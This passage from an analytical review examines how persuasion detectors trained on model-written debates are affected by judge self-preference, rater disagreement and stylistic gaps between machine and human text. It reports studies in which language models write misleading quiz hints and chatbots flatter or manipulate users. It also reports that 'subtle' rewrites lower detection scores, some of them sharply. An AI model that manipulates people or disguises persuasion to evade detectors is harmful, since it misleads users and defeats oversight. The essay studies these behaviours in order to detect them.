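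With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for LLaMA and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and LLaMA. The last result may mean that neither GPT-4o nor LLaMA favours its own students, or that they have the same preferences, since the score only measures how far two judges differ. The bias also shrank as the judge became less closely related to the generator, from 8.9% for a different model in the same series to 2.8% for a model from an older series. GPT-3.5 may have generated the debates. If so, they are probably less closely tied to GPT-4o's preferences than GPT-4o's own writing would be.

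Much of this bias seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The large judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' writing, but BERT, a small model similar to RoBERTa, could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. A detector of RoBERTa's size can therefore learn a generator's style. The bias was also worse for small students and for subjective questions, so a small detector of moral and emotional appeals may be especially prone to it.

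*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates a judge's bias toward its own model family from real differences in answer quality. The study had four families of open models judge each other's answers 9,312 times. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral, because Qwen had written the best answers and Yi the worst. The team therefore compared how different judges rated the same answers. Yi's answers, for example, got 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three. By this measure all four families showed a bias, from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, which persisted after the team controlled for human opinions of quality. Each judge also found its own family's text more predictable, and accounting for this removed 61% of the measured effect.

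Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reached a different result. They removed the effect of writing style by having models score selections instead of written text. The judges didn't favor their own selections when they didn't know who had made them, but they did favor selections labeled as their own, even when the label was false. The two studies are compatible if familiar wording causes most of the bias in ordinary text. Debates are ordinary text, so the findings of Awuni and colleagues probably apply to them better.

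All of these judges were judging quality, however, whereas GPT-4o was deciding whether an appeal was present. The bias seems to be smaller in that kind of task. In *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o labelled manipulative behaviour, such as flattery and false friendship, in the answers of 14 chatbots. The three mostly agreed on how the model families compared. One exception was favouritism towards a company's own products, where Gemini rated its own family more leniently than the other two labellers did. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring the personality traits of chatbots, replaced a Gemini labeller with a Claude one. Relative to GPT models, the trait scores of Gemini models then fell by 0.025 and those of Claude models rose by 0.016. Favouritism would produce shifts in these directions, but the shifts are tiny.

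So GPT-4o's favouritism towards GPT text is probably a minor problem for the debate labels. A more serious problem is that the generator also wrote the test. Xu and colleagues separated these two effects in machine translation by comparing how each of three models ranked on its own test and on tests from the other two. When Claude only wrote the texts to be translated and an independent program did the scoring, Claude ranked 0.09 places higher on its own test. When Claude also did the scoring, its advantage grew to 0.55 places. The figures were 0.12 and 0.26 for Gemini, and 0.24 and 0.29 for GPT, so GPT had most of its advantage even when it only wrote the texts. *Silencer* (2025) likewise found that models generally do better on tests they wrote themselves.

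Having people check the labels doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment with 410 annotators, in which those who saw a model's suggested labels tended to adopt them. Language models then looked more accurate when scored against these labels than against labels from people who had worked alone. Ji and colleagues' raters gave their own scores, which makes their ratings much more useful as a test.

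### An early test with quiz hints

*Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) tested language models as detectors of each other's manipulation. Five models wrote 140 hints for quiz questions, 20 meant to be truthful and 120 meant to push a wrong answer. Three people read the hints and judged 72 of the 120 to be false or misleading. The same five models then acted as "Manipulation Fuses", classifiers meant to block or flag a misleading message before a user saw it.

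The two best fuses were GPT-4, with a precision of 0.66, and Mixtral, an open model, with 0.68. When they could also see the prompt that produced each hint, GPT-4 caught all 72 misleading hints and Mixtral caught 93%.

The perfect recall is less impressive because many of the prompts openly asked for a false hint. GPT-4's precision was about the same with and without the prompt, so it must have flagged roughly 109 hints to catch the 72 manipulative ones, with about 37 false alarms. At most two of these were hints written to be truthful. The other 35 or so came from the 48 failed attempts at manipulation, where the model writing the hint had, for example, ignored its instructions and given the right answer. GPT-4 seems to have judged many hints by what the prompt asked for. A labeller that saw the debaters' instructions could make the same mistake, which is a reason to hide them from it.

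This small experiment was less circular than the later debate work in one respect, because people decided which hints were misleading. The overall scores combine hints from all five writers, so we can't tell from them whether a model is more lenient towards its own hints. Wilczyński and colleagues rightly also broke the results down by writer and judge, but with only 28 hints per writer, a few odd cases could change the results.

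### A grid that would separate the loops

A larger version of that breakdown could show how much of a detector's score depends on the generator and how much on the labeller. Suppose that researchers generate debates with three models from different companies and have each model label all the debates. That gives nine combinations of generator and labeller, and they train one detector on each. They then test every detector on new text from each generator and on human writing, with scores from all three models and from people who haven't seen the models' labels. For any one detector, the main comparisons are these:

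| Test text written by | Test scores from | What a lower correlation would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same generator | Same labeller | Nothing: this is the baseline |
| Different generator | Same labeller | The detector relied on its generator's style |
| Same generator | Different model | It learned quirks of its labeller |
| Different generator | Different model | Both, and perhaps more than their sum |
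| Same generator | People | It learned judgements that people don't share, or the human ratings are noisy |
| People | People | Any of these, or real differences in how people persuade |

Ji and colleagues have results for the baseline and for both tests with human scores. They changed neither the generator nor the model that labelled the test, so their results can't separate style from labelling quirks.

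The test that changes both the generator and the labeller matters because the two effects may compound, as they did in translation. Suppose the baseline is 0.92, a new generator alone lowers it to 0.88, and a new labeller alone lowers it to 0.80. If the losses add up, changing both should give 0.76. A result of 0.65 would mean that the generator and labeller had been reinforcing each other.

Earlier findings suggest that researchers should compare different labellers on the same text, as Awuni and colleagues did, because one generator may write more obvious rhetoric than another. They should use more than two model families, since a pair like GPT-4o and LLaMA might agree because they share a bias. They should also vary the judge that sends arguments back for revision, or they could keep the first drafts and test on those.

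Part of the grid would take little work to fill in. Ji and colleagues promised to release their synthetic dataset, and their test set was a tenth of its size, or 1,142 arguments. Having another company's model rate that many arguments five times each would take 5,710 sets of ratings, a tenth of what the original labels needed.

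## Do people agree with the labels, and with each other?

Labels from a second model would show how far the detector has learned GPT-4o's own habits, but checking whether the labels match what people see in an argument requires human readers. Ji and colleagues collected readers' ratings, but the readers disagreed with each other so often that their ratings are an unreliable standard.

### The rating study

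Ji and colleagues recruited their 355 college-educated raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After the training and the quiz, each person rated eight arguments from the synthetic debates and two from US presidential debates held between 2000 and 2012, using a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The quiz had asked only for a yes or no on clear examples, so passing it didn't show that someone could place a borderline case on that scale.

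The participants rated 728 synthetic arguments and 182 from the presidential debates, with an average of about 3.9 ratings per argument. Ji and colleagues kept the 587 synthetic and 147 presidential arguments that had at least three ratings, and averaged the ratings for each.

The participants and GPT-4o got slightly different instructions. The participants' definition of an emotional argument ended with "rather than relying on rational or moral appeals". The definition in the paper, which the researchers say they also gave GPT-4o, omits this phrase. If a speaker is furious about an injustice, GPT-4o could rate the speech 5 for both emotional and moral, while a careful participant might give it a lower emotional rating because it relies on a moral appeal. This difference in wording may explain some of the disagreement between people and GPT-4o.

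### People disagree far more than the personas do

Ji and colleagues calculated Cohen's κ between pairs of people and between GPT-4o's personas, first with all five answers and then with similar answers merged. The figures are averages over the four strategies.

| Answers | κ between people | κ between GPT-4o personas |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.148 | 0.541 |
| Yes, uncertain, no | 0.281 | 0.680 |
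| Yes, anything else | 0.321 | 0.798 |

If half of all answers were "yes", a κ of 0.321 would mean that two people agreed on 66% of arguments, compared with 50% by chance. Under the same assumption, the personas would agree on 90%.

Ji and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between people to the fine answer scale. They are partly right, since ordinary κ treats "probably yes" and "definitely yes" as a complete disagreement, and merging such answers doubles κ to 0.321. But even then, people often disagree about whether a strategy is present at all. Merging also raises the personas' agreement, so the gap between people and personas doesn't close.

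The researchers conclude that GPT-4o is the more reliable annotator. This is true in the technical sense of reliability, which is that repeated measurements give similar results. But reliable labels may not be valid, meaning they may not measure what they are supposed to measure. For example, a program that labeled an argument emotional whenever it contained an exclamation mark would give the same labels every time, so its κ would be 1, but its labels would not be valid. The personas' high κ shows that GPT-4o applies some rule consistently, but not that the rule is the right one.

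Five personas provide fewer than five independent opinions. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent votes as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of raters and ρ here is the average correlation between their errors. The result is n if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured this correlation for 21 combinations of model and prompt that judged product labels for online shops. It was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. With ρ = 0.53, five raters count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.53) ≈ 1.6 independent votes. Changing the prompt, which is all a persona does, added little independence compared with changing the model family.

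Asking the same model again helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same answer by one model carried as much information as between one and two independent ratings. For the model with the least correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised that number from 1.81 to 1.89. Both studies used tasks with clearer right answers than judging rhetoric has, so they are only a rough guide to how many independent ratings GPT-4o's five personas provide. The number is unlikely to be much more than two.

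Using models from different companies would help, but less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On the main dataset, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

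In persuasion research, different models don't always agree with each other either. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, three models labelled charity appeals with 41 strategies, and all three chose the same one only 34.1% of the time. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models generally agreed with each other less than human annotators did, especially on the more subjective strategies, which is the opposite of what Ji and colleagues found. GPT-4o's personas probably agreed so often largely because they were all the same model.

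### How well could any detector match these ratings?

Ji and colleagues also measured how well GPT-4o's ratings agree with people's, which is better evidence for GPT-4o than its consistency. They first compared each person's rating with the average rating from the other people who had seen the same argument, and the mean Spearman correlation was 0.330. When they compared a single GPT-4o persona's ratings with the same averages, the mean correlation was 0.514. The persona's correlation was higher than the individual person's on all four strategies.

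These figures can also be used to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation any detector could reach with the human ratings given how much those ratings vary. Ji and colleagues did not make the estimate below, which rests on some simplifying assumptions.

Let r be the correlation between two people's ratings, which is also the reliability of a single rater. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

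R_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Each argument has about four raters, so each person is compared with the average of three others. The expected correlation is √(r × R₃), where r is the reliability of a single rater and R₃ is the reliability of a three-person average. Setting this equal to 0.330 gives r ≈ 0.23. The reliability of a four-person average is then R₄ = 4 × 0.23 / (1 + 3 × 0.23) ≈ 0.54.

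Now imagine a perfect detector that knew what an unlimited number of such people would say on average. Its correlation with the average of only four of them would be √0.54 ≈ 0.74. Dividing the real detector's correlation by the ceiling estimates how well it would match people if their ratings had no random error:

| Strategy | One person and the others | Estimated ceiling | Detector and people | Corrected for noise |
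|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.357 | 0.76 | 0.607 | 0.80 |
| Empirical | 0.308 | 0.72 | 0.637 | 0.88 |
| Emotional | 0.264 | 0.68 | 0.644 | 0.95 |
| Moral | 0.392 | 0.78 | 0.729 | 0.93 |

The detector's average correlation falls from 0.91 with GPT-4o's labels to 0.65 with people's. If GPT-4o's labels matched the ideal human average perfectly, the expected correlation with people's labels would be about 0.91 × 0.74 ≈ 0.67, so rater noise could account for nearly all of the fall. Causal arguments are the main exception, with an expected correlation of 0.67 and an actual one of 0.61. People and GPT-4o may really disagree about what counts as a causal argument, perhaps because almost any argument about policy mentions a consequence.

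The calculation assumes that the raters are interchangeable, that their errors are independent, that every argument had four ratings, and that a formula meant for ordinary correlations also works for rank correlations. The assumption of four ratings makes little difference. The discarded arguments had at most two each, so the rest probably averaged about 4.5, which would put the ceiling at 0.75. The choice of arguments matters more. Many of the debates contain clear-cut examples, on which people agree more easily, so the ceiling for mixed or subtle arguments is probably lower. The corrected figures are also imprecise, so I wouldn't read much into the difference between 0.88 and 0.95.

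The same arithmetic supports Ji and colleagues' preference for GPT-4o as a labeller. One rating from GPT-4o seems to predict the average judgement of people like these about as well as the average of four people's ratings does. The average of three people's ratings has a reliability of about 0.47, so nothing should correlate with it above √0.47 ≈ 0.69. The single persona's correlation of 0.514 therefore implies a correlation of about 0.75 with the average of a very large number of such people. The average of four people would reach 0.74.

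That makes GPT-4o a good choice for predicting how a briefly trained reader would label an argument, but it doesn't show that the reader's label is correct. If people and GPT-4o both take any mention of suffering for an emotional appeal, they will both mislabel a dry clinical description of a disease, and their shared mistake will raise the correlation. The noise correction can't remove such errors, because it counts whatever people have in common as the truth. The people in the comparison were also paid volunteers who had taken a short lesson. Experts in rhetoric might agree more with each other and less with GPT-4o.

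### Agreement in other persuasion studies

Agreement was low in *Argument Collapse* (2026) too, as it was among Ji and colleagues' volunteers. The study compares essays on public controversies by people and by language models. Two of its authors labelled the same 83 paragraphs, and their κ was 0.49 both for the type of writing and for each paragraph's role in the argument. The study scored its model against adjudicated labels, which were settled after the annotators' differences had been reviewed. The model's κ was 0.71 for the type of writing but only 0.44 for the role. Ji and colleagues have no adjudicated labels, so they can't tell a careless rating from a considered one.

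Using more raters also makes the labels more reliable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ten raters as inconsistent as Ji and colleagues' would raise the noise ceiling from 0.74 to about 0.87. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 9 to 11 people coded each of 300 sentences for rhetorical strategies, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority vote at κ = 0.62.

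The overall figure combines strategies with very different levels of agreement. κ was 0.79 for Socratic questioning but only 0.24 for stories and metaphors, even though GPT-4o matched the people's majority label on 98% of sentences for the latter. The people found three examples and GPT-4o found five, with only one in common, and nearly all the agreement was on sentences that contained neither a story nor a metaphor.

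Asking annotators to compare texts may also improve agreement, because they don't each have to decide how much emotion deserves a "probably yes". In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), three annotators judged which of two texts used more persuasive language, and by how much. Across 2,697 pairs, their agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's α, a measure similar to κ that can handle several raters and give partial credit for near misses. That partial credit makes α hard to compare with Ji and colleagues' κ.

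Some high agreement scores come from an easier test than comparing independent readers. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021), a research competition covering 22 propaganda techniques in memes, reports an agreement score (α) of 0.83 between one annotator and the final labels, which the team had consolidated from the annotators' earlier work.

An overall agreement score also can't show whether annotators would recognise a technique that never came up in the texts they labelled. The training and development data for the 2023 competition on persuasion techniques had 26,663 samples covering six languages and 23 techniques, but *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023), which describes one entry, notes that some techniques had no examples in some languages.

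### Testing whether a model can replace the annotators

Researchers often report a model's correlation with human labels and leave readers to decide whether it is high enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three annotators, who should each label at least 30 of the same items, preferably 50 to 100.

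The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how close the model and that person come to the remaining annotators on each item. Suppose the model does at least as well as the person on 70 of 100 arguments and the person does at least as well as the model on 65, with 35 ties counted for both. Their rates are 0.70 and 0.65. Because a model is cheaper, the test subtracts 0.1 from the person's rate for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. If the person is a crowd worker, the model's 0.70 has to beat 0.55 by more than chance would explain. After a correction for running several tests, the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

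Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. They warn that weak annotators can make a model look good, and ask researchers always to report how well the annotators agreed. Ji and colleagues report this agreement. Their comparison with the left-out average resembles Calderon and colleagues' test, but they compare only average correlations and don't test how many individual annotators the model beats. That would have been difficult because each participant rated only eight synthetic arguments.

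A newer version removes that obstacle. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of samples. If human agreement were 0.23, disagreement would be 0.77, so agreement would have to fall by less than 0.077 in those samples.

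The test seems to work when there is a known answer to check against. On a set of labelled photographs, it passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. For persuasion, the team used ratings of how persuasive arguments were, from a dataset published by Anthropic, on which human agreement was 0.31. With the standard prompt, none of the 11 models passed, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. The best model lowered agreement to 0.18. Readers differ more over how persuasive an argument is than over whether it cites evidence, so this result doesn't show that models would fail on Ji and colleagues' task.

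The newer test wouldn't require new human ratings. Ji and colleagues already have 587 synthetic arguments with at least three ratings each, and about 100 arguments are often enough. GPT-4o would have a good chance of passing, since its ratings appear to match an individual person's better than another person's do. It could still fail by using the scale differently. If it rated everything a point higher than people did, its rank correlation with them would stay the same but α would drop.

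Even if the model passed, the result would need careful interpretation. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below 0.1 even a model that labelled at random began to pass. The volunteers reached that minimum on two answers (κ = 0.321) but not on five (κ = 0.148). Like the noise ceiling, the test also can't detect errors that the model shares with people.

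### When disagreement is information

Some of the disagreement counted as error so far surely is error, since paid participants can misread a question or rush. But some arguments support more than one reading. One of Ji and colleagues' debaters, told to argue morally against censorship, wrote that it "can lead to the suppression of diverse perspectives" and went on to defend the right to free speech. One reader may see a prediction about consequences with a principle added, while another may see an argument from principle throughout. Both would have understood the definitions, but the average of their ratings would describe neither reading.

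Calderon and colleagues accept that disagreement in subjective tasks can be "a feature rather than a flaw". They give the example of hate speech, where the one annotator who notices an offensive remark often belongs to an underrepresented group. But they also prove that the ideal model under their standard test always gives the majority's answer, or the average when the labels are numbers, so a model can get a perfect score by leaving out every minority view, including that annotator's.

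Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running their test separately within each group of annotators. They did this with safety ratings of chatbot conversations, dividing 123 annotators into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all the annotators were pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B also passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, and one of them also failed in two other groups, though every failure was narrow. They also offer a stricter test, which a model fails if it makes the labels much more uniform than people's.

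GPT-4o's personas might well fail that stricter test. Ji and colleagues intended them to reproduce the variety among human annotators, so they should have disagreed about as much as people do. Their κ on five answers was 0.541, compared with 0.148 for people, even though those people all had a college education and so differed less in at least that respect. Carelessness explains part of the gap, but the personas probably also missed real differences in how people read an argument. A detector trained on the personas' average can't recover those differences, while one trained on the full spread of human ratings could at least indicate that readers are likely to disagree.

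## How does machine-written persuasion differ from human-written persuasion?

A detector depends on its training texts as well as their labels, and language models wrote every argument that Ji and colleagues used for training. If people argue differently, the result is a distribution gap, a systematic difference between the texts the detector was trained on and the texts it is later used on.

A difference between machine-written and human-written persuasion harms a detector only if the detector relies on the feature that differs. Suppose the word "imagine" appears in 60% of the emotional arguments in the machine-written training debates and in 2% of the rest. Seeing it multiplies the odds that an argument is emotional by 60/2 = 30, so training gives the word a lot of weight. Suppose also that people use it in 6% of their emotional arguments and 3% of the rest. In human writing the word should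 only double the odds, and 94% of emotional arguments don't contain it. The detector would raise false alarms when the word appears and miss many emotional arguments that don't use it.

### Sixteen machine versions of each human text

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, measured the differences by having models produce their own versions of human texts. The originals came from three existing collections: online news in six languages, posts on X by diplomats and officials of major powers, and ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. The team usually took 500 persuasive passages from each collection, counting each news language separately. Four models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) then each wrote four versions of every passage:

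- **Paraphrase:** the same meaning and the same level of persuasion in new words.
- **Subtle rewrite:** the same meaning, with persuasion that is "more subtle and harder to detect".
- **Intensified rewrite:** the same meaning, with a stronger persuasive effect.
- **Open-ended text:** a new persuasive text based only on a neutral one-sentence summary of the original.

The resulting dataset, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 texts, 24,000 of them in English. Paraphrases and rewrites keep the human writer's argument, so they differ from the original mainly in wording. In open-ended text, the model generates both the argument and the wording, so these texts are the closest match to the simulated debates, whose agents received a stance and a strategy but no human argument.

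Two trained annotators checked 400 of the English texts. Both accepted 88.2% of them as true to the source, persuasive and in line with the instructions. Most failures were small factual changes, and both annotators accepted 97.7% of the texts on the persuasion criteria alone.

### Denser, more varied and less repetitive

Modzelewski and colleagues used a program that measures 196 features of a text's style. For each feature, they subtracted the human original's value from the machine version's value. Paired Cohen's d is the average of these differences divided by their standard deviation. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 1 means that the machine version has the higher value in about 84% of pairs. These are the results for GPT-4.1 Mini in English:

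| Feature | Paraphrase | Subtle | Intensified | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different content words per word of text | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| Share of content words | 0.65 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Share of function words | −0.58 | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.73 |
| Repeated words | −0.75 | −0.76 | −0.82 | −0.85 |

Content words, such as nouns and adjectives, carry most of a sentence's meaning, while function words, such as "the", "of" and "you", hold the sentence together. Gemini and Gemma showed much the same pattern. Llama's paraphrases and rewrites did too, but their sentences were also longer than the human ones.

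Length explains only part of the largest figures. The English open-ended texts average 60 words and the human texts 117, and shorter texts have less room for repetition. But the paraphrases average 111 words and the intensified rewrites 118, and they differ from the originals in the same direction.

The language also varied with the type of instruction. GPT-4.1 Mini's subtle rewrites contained more uses of "might" (d = 0.45), more plain statements (d = 0.47), and fewer uses of "you" and "I". Its intensified rewrites had more comparatives and superlatives, such as "faster" and "best". Open-ended texts had more commands (d = 0.60 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 1.25 for Gemma).

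In contrast, *AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) found less varied vocabulary in replies by three language models than in human replies on ChangeMyView. The two studies set different tasks, and measures of variety also fall as texts get longer, so varied vocabulary isn't a dependable sign of machine writing. Differences in manner may matter more for detection. The machine replies were well justified, positive in tone and openly respectful, like textbook arguments. They were also more emotional than the human replies, especially in expressing anticipation and trust, and imitated the style of the original post more closely.

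If the simulated debates lean towards the same emotions, a detector trained on them may have had few examples of anger. Ji and colleagues' definition of an emotional argument lists eight feelings, including frustration, fear and hope, but not anger. The labelling examples given to GPT-4o do include one angry complaint.

Style alone was often enough to identify machine-written text. Modzelewski and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the 196 features to separate GPT-4.1 Mini's texts from the human originals. Accuracy was 74–76% for paraphrases, 83–87% for the two kinds of rewrite and 97–98% for open-ended text. They didn't try to separate the style of machine persuasion from that of machine writing in general, so recipes written by a model might show many of the same features.

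Because of this, a classifier can score almost perfectly just by recognising machine-written text if all the persuasive examples in its training set come from a model and all the neutral ones come from people. Ji and colleagues avoided this problem because models wrote both the "use" and the "avoid" arguments. Their detector can't gain anything by distinguishing machine writing from human writing, but it can still learn the particular style models use when told to be emotional.

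### Overt persuasion is easy to detect, subtle persuasion isn't

Modzelewski and colleagues also used their four models as detectors, without training them for the task or giving them labelled examples. They gave each model a definition of persuasion and told it to answer yes or no, and to say no when unsure. Each test combined 500 non-persuasive human texts with 500 persuasive texts, which were either the human originals or one set of machine versions.

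The English results cover 12 combinations of detector and collection. On average, the F1 score was 9.75% higher for open-ended machine text than for human text, and 5.33% higher for intensified rewrites. Paraphrases made almost no difference (0.67% lower), but subtle rewrites cut the score by 20.42%. The order was the same in the other five languages. The average hides a wide range, as three cases show:

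| Detector and collection | Human | Subtle | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, English news | 0.740 | 0.403 | 0.896 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English news | 0.755 | 0.652 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ChangeMyView | 0.667 | 0.629 | 0.677 |

GPT-4.1 Mini's fall on news is the worst of the 12, and Gemini looks far more robust. A little algebra shows that Gemini's advantage comes partly from saying yes more often. With equal numbers of persuasive and non-persuasive texts,

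F1 = 2r / (r + f + 1),

where r is recall and f is the share of non-persuasive texts that the detector wrongly flags. The non-persuasive texts are the same in every test on a collection, so f is fixed and only r can change. GPT-4.1 Mini scored exactly 0.8969 on the open-ended news texts of three different generators, which strongly suggests that it caught all of them. Setting r = 1 gives f ≈ 0.23. With that value, its recall was about 72% on the human originals and 31% on the subtle rewrites. The same method puts Gemini's recall on subtle rewrites at about 71%, but its false-alarm rate at 46%.

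On ChangeMyView, Gemini flagged about 95% of the texts labelled non-persuasive as persuasive. It scored 0.667 on the human texts, the same as a program that called every text persuasive, so its small drop on subtle rewrites doesn't measure robustness. These errors may be due more to the labels than to the model. Everyone who replies in that forum is trying to change someone's mind, so the "non-persuasive" texts are probably failed attempts at persuasion, which a detector of persuasive language could reasonably flag.

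Subtle rewrites might also be harder to detect because they contain less persuasion. The annotators' check is evidence against this, but not conclusive. The annotators had to compare each text with its prompt, so they knew what the model had been asked to do, and they could count any claim with a supporting explanation as persuasion. Nobody tested whether the subtle versions still changed readers' minds. If toning down the language also removed most of the effect, missing these texts would matter less than it seems from the F1 scores.

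### What this implies for training on debates

Modzelewski and colleagues prompted their detectors rather than training them on synthetic data, so their results apply to trained detectors only by inference, though the inference is fairly strong. The open instructions and revisions in Ji and colleagues' debates should produce obvious persuasion, like the open-ended and intensified texts. A detector trained and tested on such examples will probably score better than it would on persuasion that someone has tried to hide.

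A trained detector has the advantage over a yes-or-no prompt of giving a score. A subtle appeal that scores 0.3 can still rank above a text with no appeal, and a user could lower the alarm threshold. Whether the scores behave that way on subtle text would need testing.

Adding subtle rewrites to the training data could help, but only if they are labelled correctly. If GPT-4o missed subtle persuasion as often as GPT-4.1 Mini did on news, it would label most of the new examples as clean, and the detector would learn to ignore the persuasion it was meant to detect. It would be safer to rewrite human-written passages that people have already labelled and keep the original labels, with a person checking a sample to make sure the rewrites still contain the persuasive appeal.

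### What politicians take for granted

Some differences lie in a text's presuppositions, which are the things it takes for granted instead of asserting. When the Italian politician Giorgia Meloni promised to "smash the Euromonster", her listeners had to accept that the European Union is a monster in order to follow the sentence, even though she didn't argue for that claim.

Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025), in *ChatGPT for President!*, compared eight speeches by Giorgia Meloni, Elly Schlein, Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen with eight imitations by GPT-4. The prompt gave the politician's name and party, the occasion, the topic and the opening lines of the real speech. The researchers counted "potentially manipulative" presuppositions, which are those that carry a questionable or partisan claim. They define manipulation as communication that benefits the speaker at the listener's expense,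 so even a true presupposition can count.

The imitations contained more of these presuppositions than the real speeches, but with less variety. GPT-4 mostly used them to state a position, typically with verbs of change such as "defend", "build" and "strengthen". The imitation Le Pen wants a Europe that "defends its borders", while the imitation Schlein defends "an open, multicultural Europe". Six such verbs appeared 17 times in about 6,900 characters of imitation Schlein, but only twice in about 10,300 characters of her real speeches. The real politicians often used presuppositions to attack, putting the attack in a noun phrase such as Schlein's "your inhuman decree". Garassino and colleagues suggest that safety training may have steered GPT-4 away from this kind of hostility.

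Sixteen texts is a small sample, and the coders found it hard to judge the purpose of a presupposition, with a κ between 0.43 and 0.78 before they settled or discarded the disputed cases. Still, the preference for stating positions over attacking fits the respectful tone that Dönmez and colleagues found. This preference could affect a moral detector in particular. "Your inhuman decree" passes a moral judgement in a single adjective without arguing for it, whereas Ji and colleagues' debaters had to write arguments that a judge would recognise as moral, so their detector may have seen few moral judgements made in passing.

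### Which side the model leans towards

Simulated debaters can also differ from people in the opinions they end up with. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) showed this with models from 2023 in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. Simulated Republicans and Democrats debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and after each round they rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. A third agent, told only "You are an American", showed the model's default opinion. The partisans drifted towards that default, even when the third agent was absent. Two simulated Republicans debating each other became more moderate, whereas people in like-minded groups often become more extreme. When the team trained one model on 2,000 answers written from a Republican point of view, the default moved and the other agents' opinions moved with it.

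Newer work still finds a political lean. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) tested several model families on conversations reconstructed from Debate.org and on controlled versions of them. The models were more likely to adopt the views of left-leaning users than those of right-leaning users, though further training on different political material could change this. According to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), Bandaru and colleagues found in 2025 that debates between models converge on left-leaning positions even when the agents have opposing identities.

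Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains how a slight lean can take over a group, using a formula from the physics of magnets. If each agent chooses between two options, scored −1 and +1, the group's average opinion m changes from round to round as

m(next) = tanh[(J × m + h) / T].

J is the pull of the other agents' opinions, h is the model's initial lean and T is the amount of randomness in its answers. If J = 1, h = 0.05 and the group starts evenly split, the average settles at about 0.05 when T = 2, so the lean stays slight. When T = 0.5, the average climbs to about 0.97, or near-unanimity. In Okawa's experiments, groups of GPT models that picked shares or judged answers reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds when randomness was low. More randomness, or a mixture of different agents, made this less likely.

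For a detector of rhetorical strategies, this bias is probably less serious than the differences in style. Ji and colleagues' debaters rarely gave way, and each side of every topic had to argue both with and without each strategy, so a political position shouldn't predict the label. But a model may still write weaker or blander arguments for a side it would normally oppose. The detector would then train on poorer examples of, say, conservative moral appeals, and might underrate them in real speeches. Comparing its errors on left-wing and right-wing texts written by humans would show whether it does.

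### What the debate recipe leaves out

Ji and colleagues designed their debates to be concise, relevant and free of filler. This makes the debates efficient training data, but they lack much of what surrounds persuasion in ordinary conversation. The last column is a judgement about the likely effect on a detector, because no experiment has removed these features one at a time.

| What is missing | Why | Likely importance |
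|---|---|---|
| Small talk | The prompts ask for arguments, and checks catch debates that go off topic | High: every training text is an argument |
| Long turns | The limit is about 75 words | High for speeches and long posts |
| Rudeness | No step forbids it, but models tend to be respectful | High for emotional and moral appeals |
| Rapport | Editing removes phrases such as "I understand" | Moderate, and higher for chatbots |
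| Repetition | The agents redo a round that repeats the last one | Moderate for slogans, otherwise low |
| Rambling and typing errors | Models write tidy prose | Probably low |

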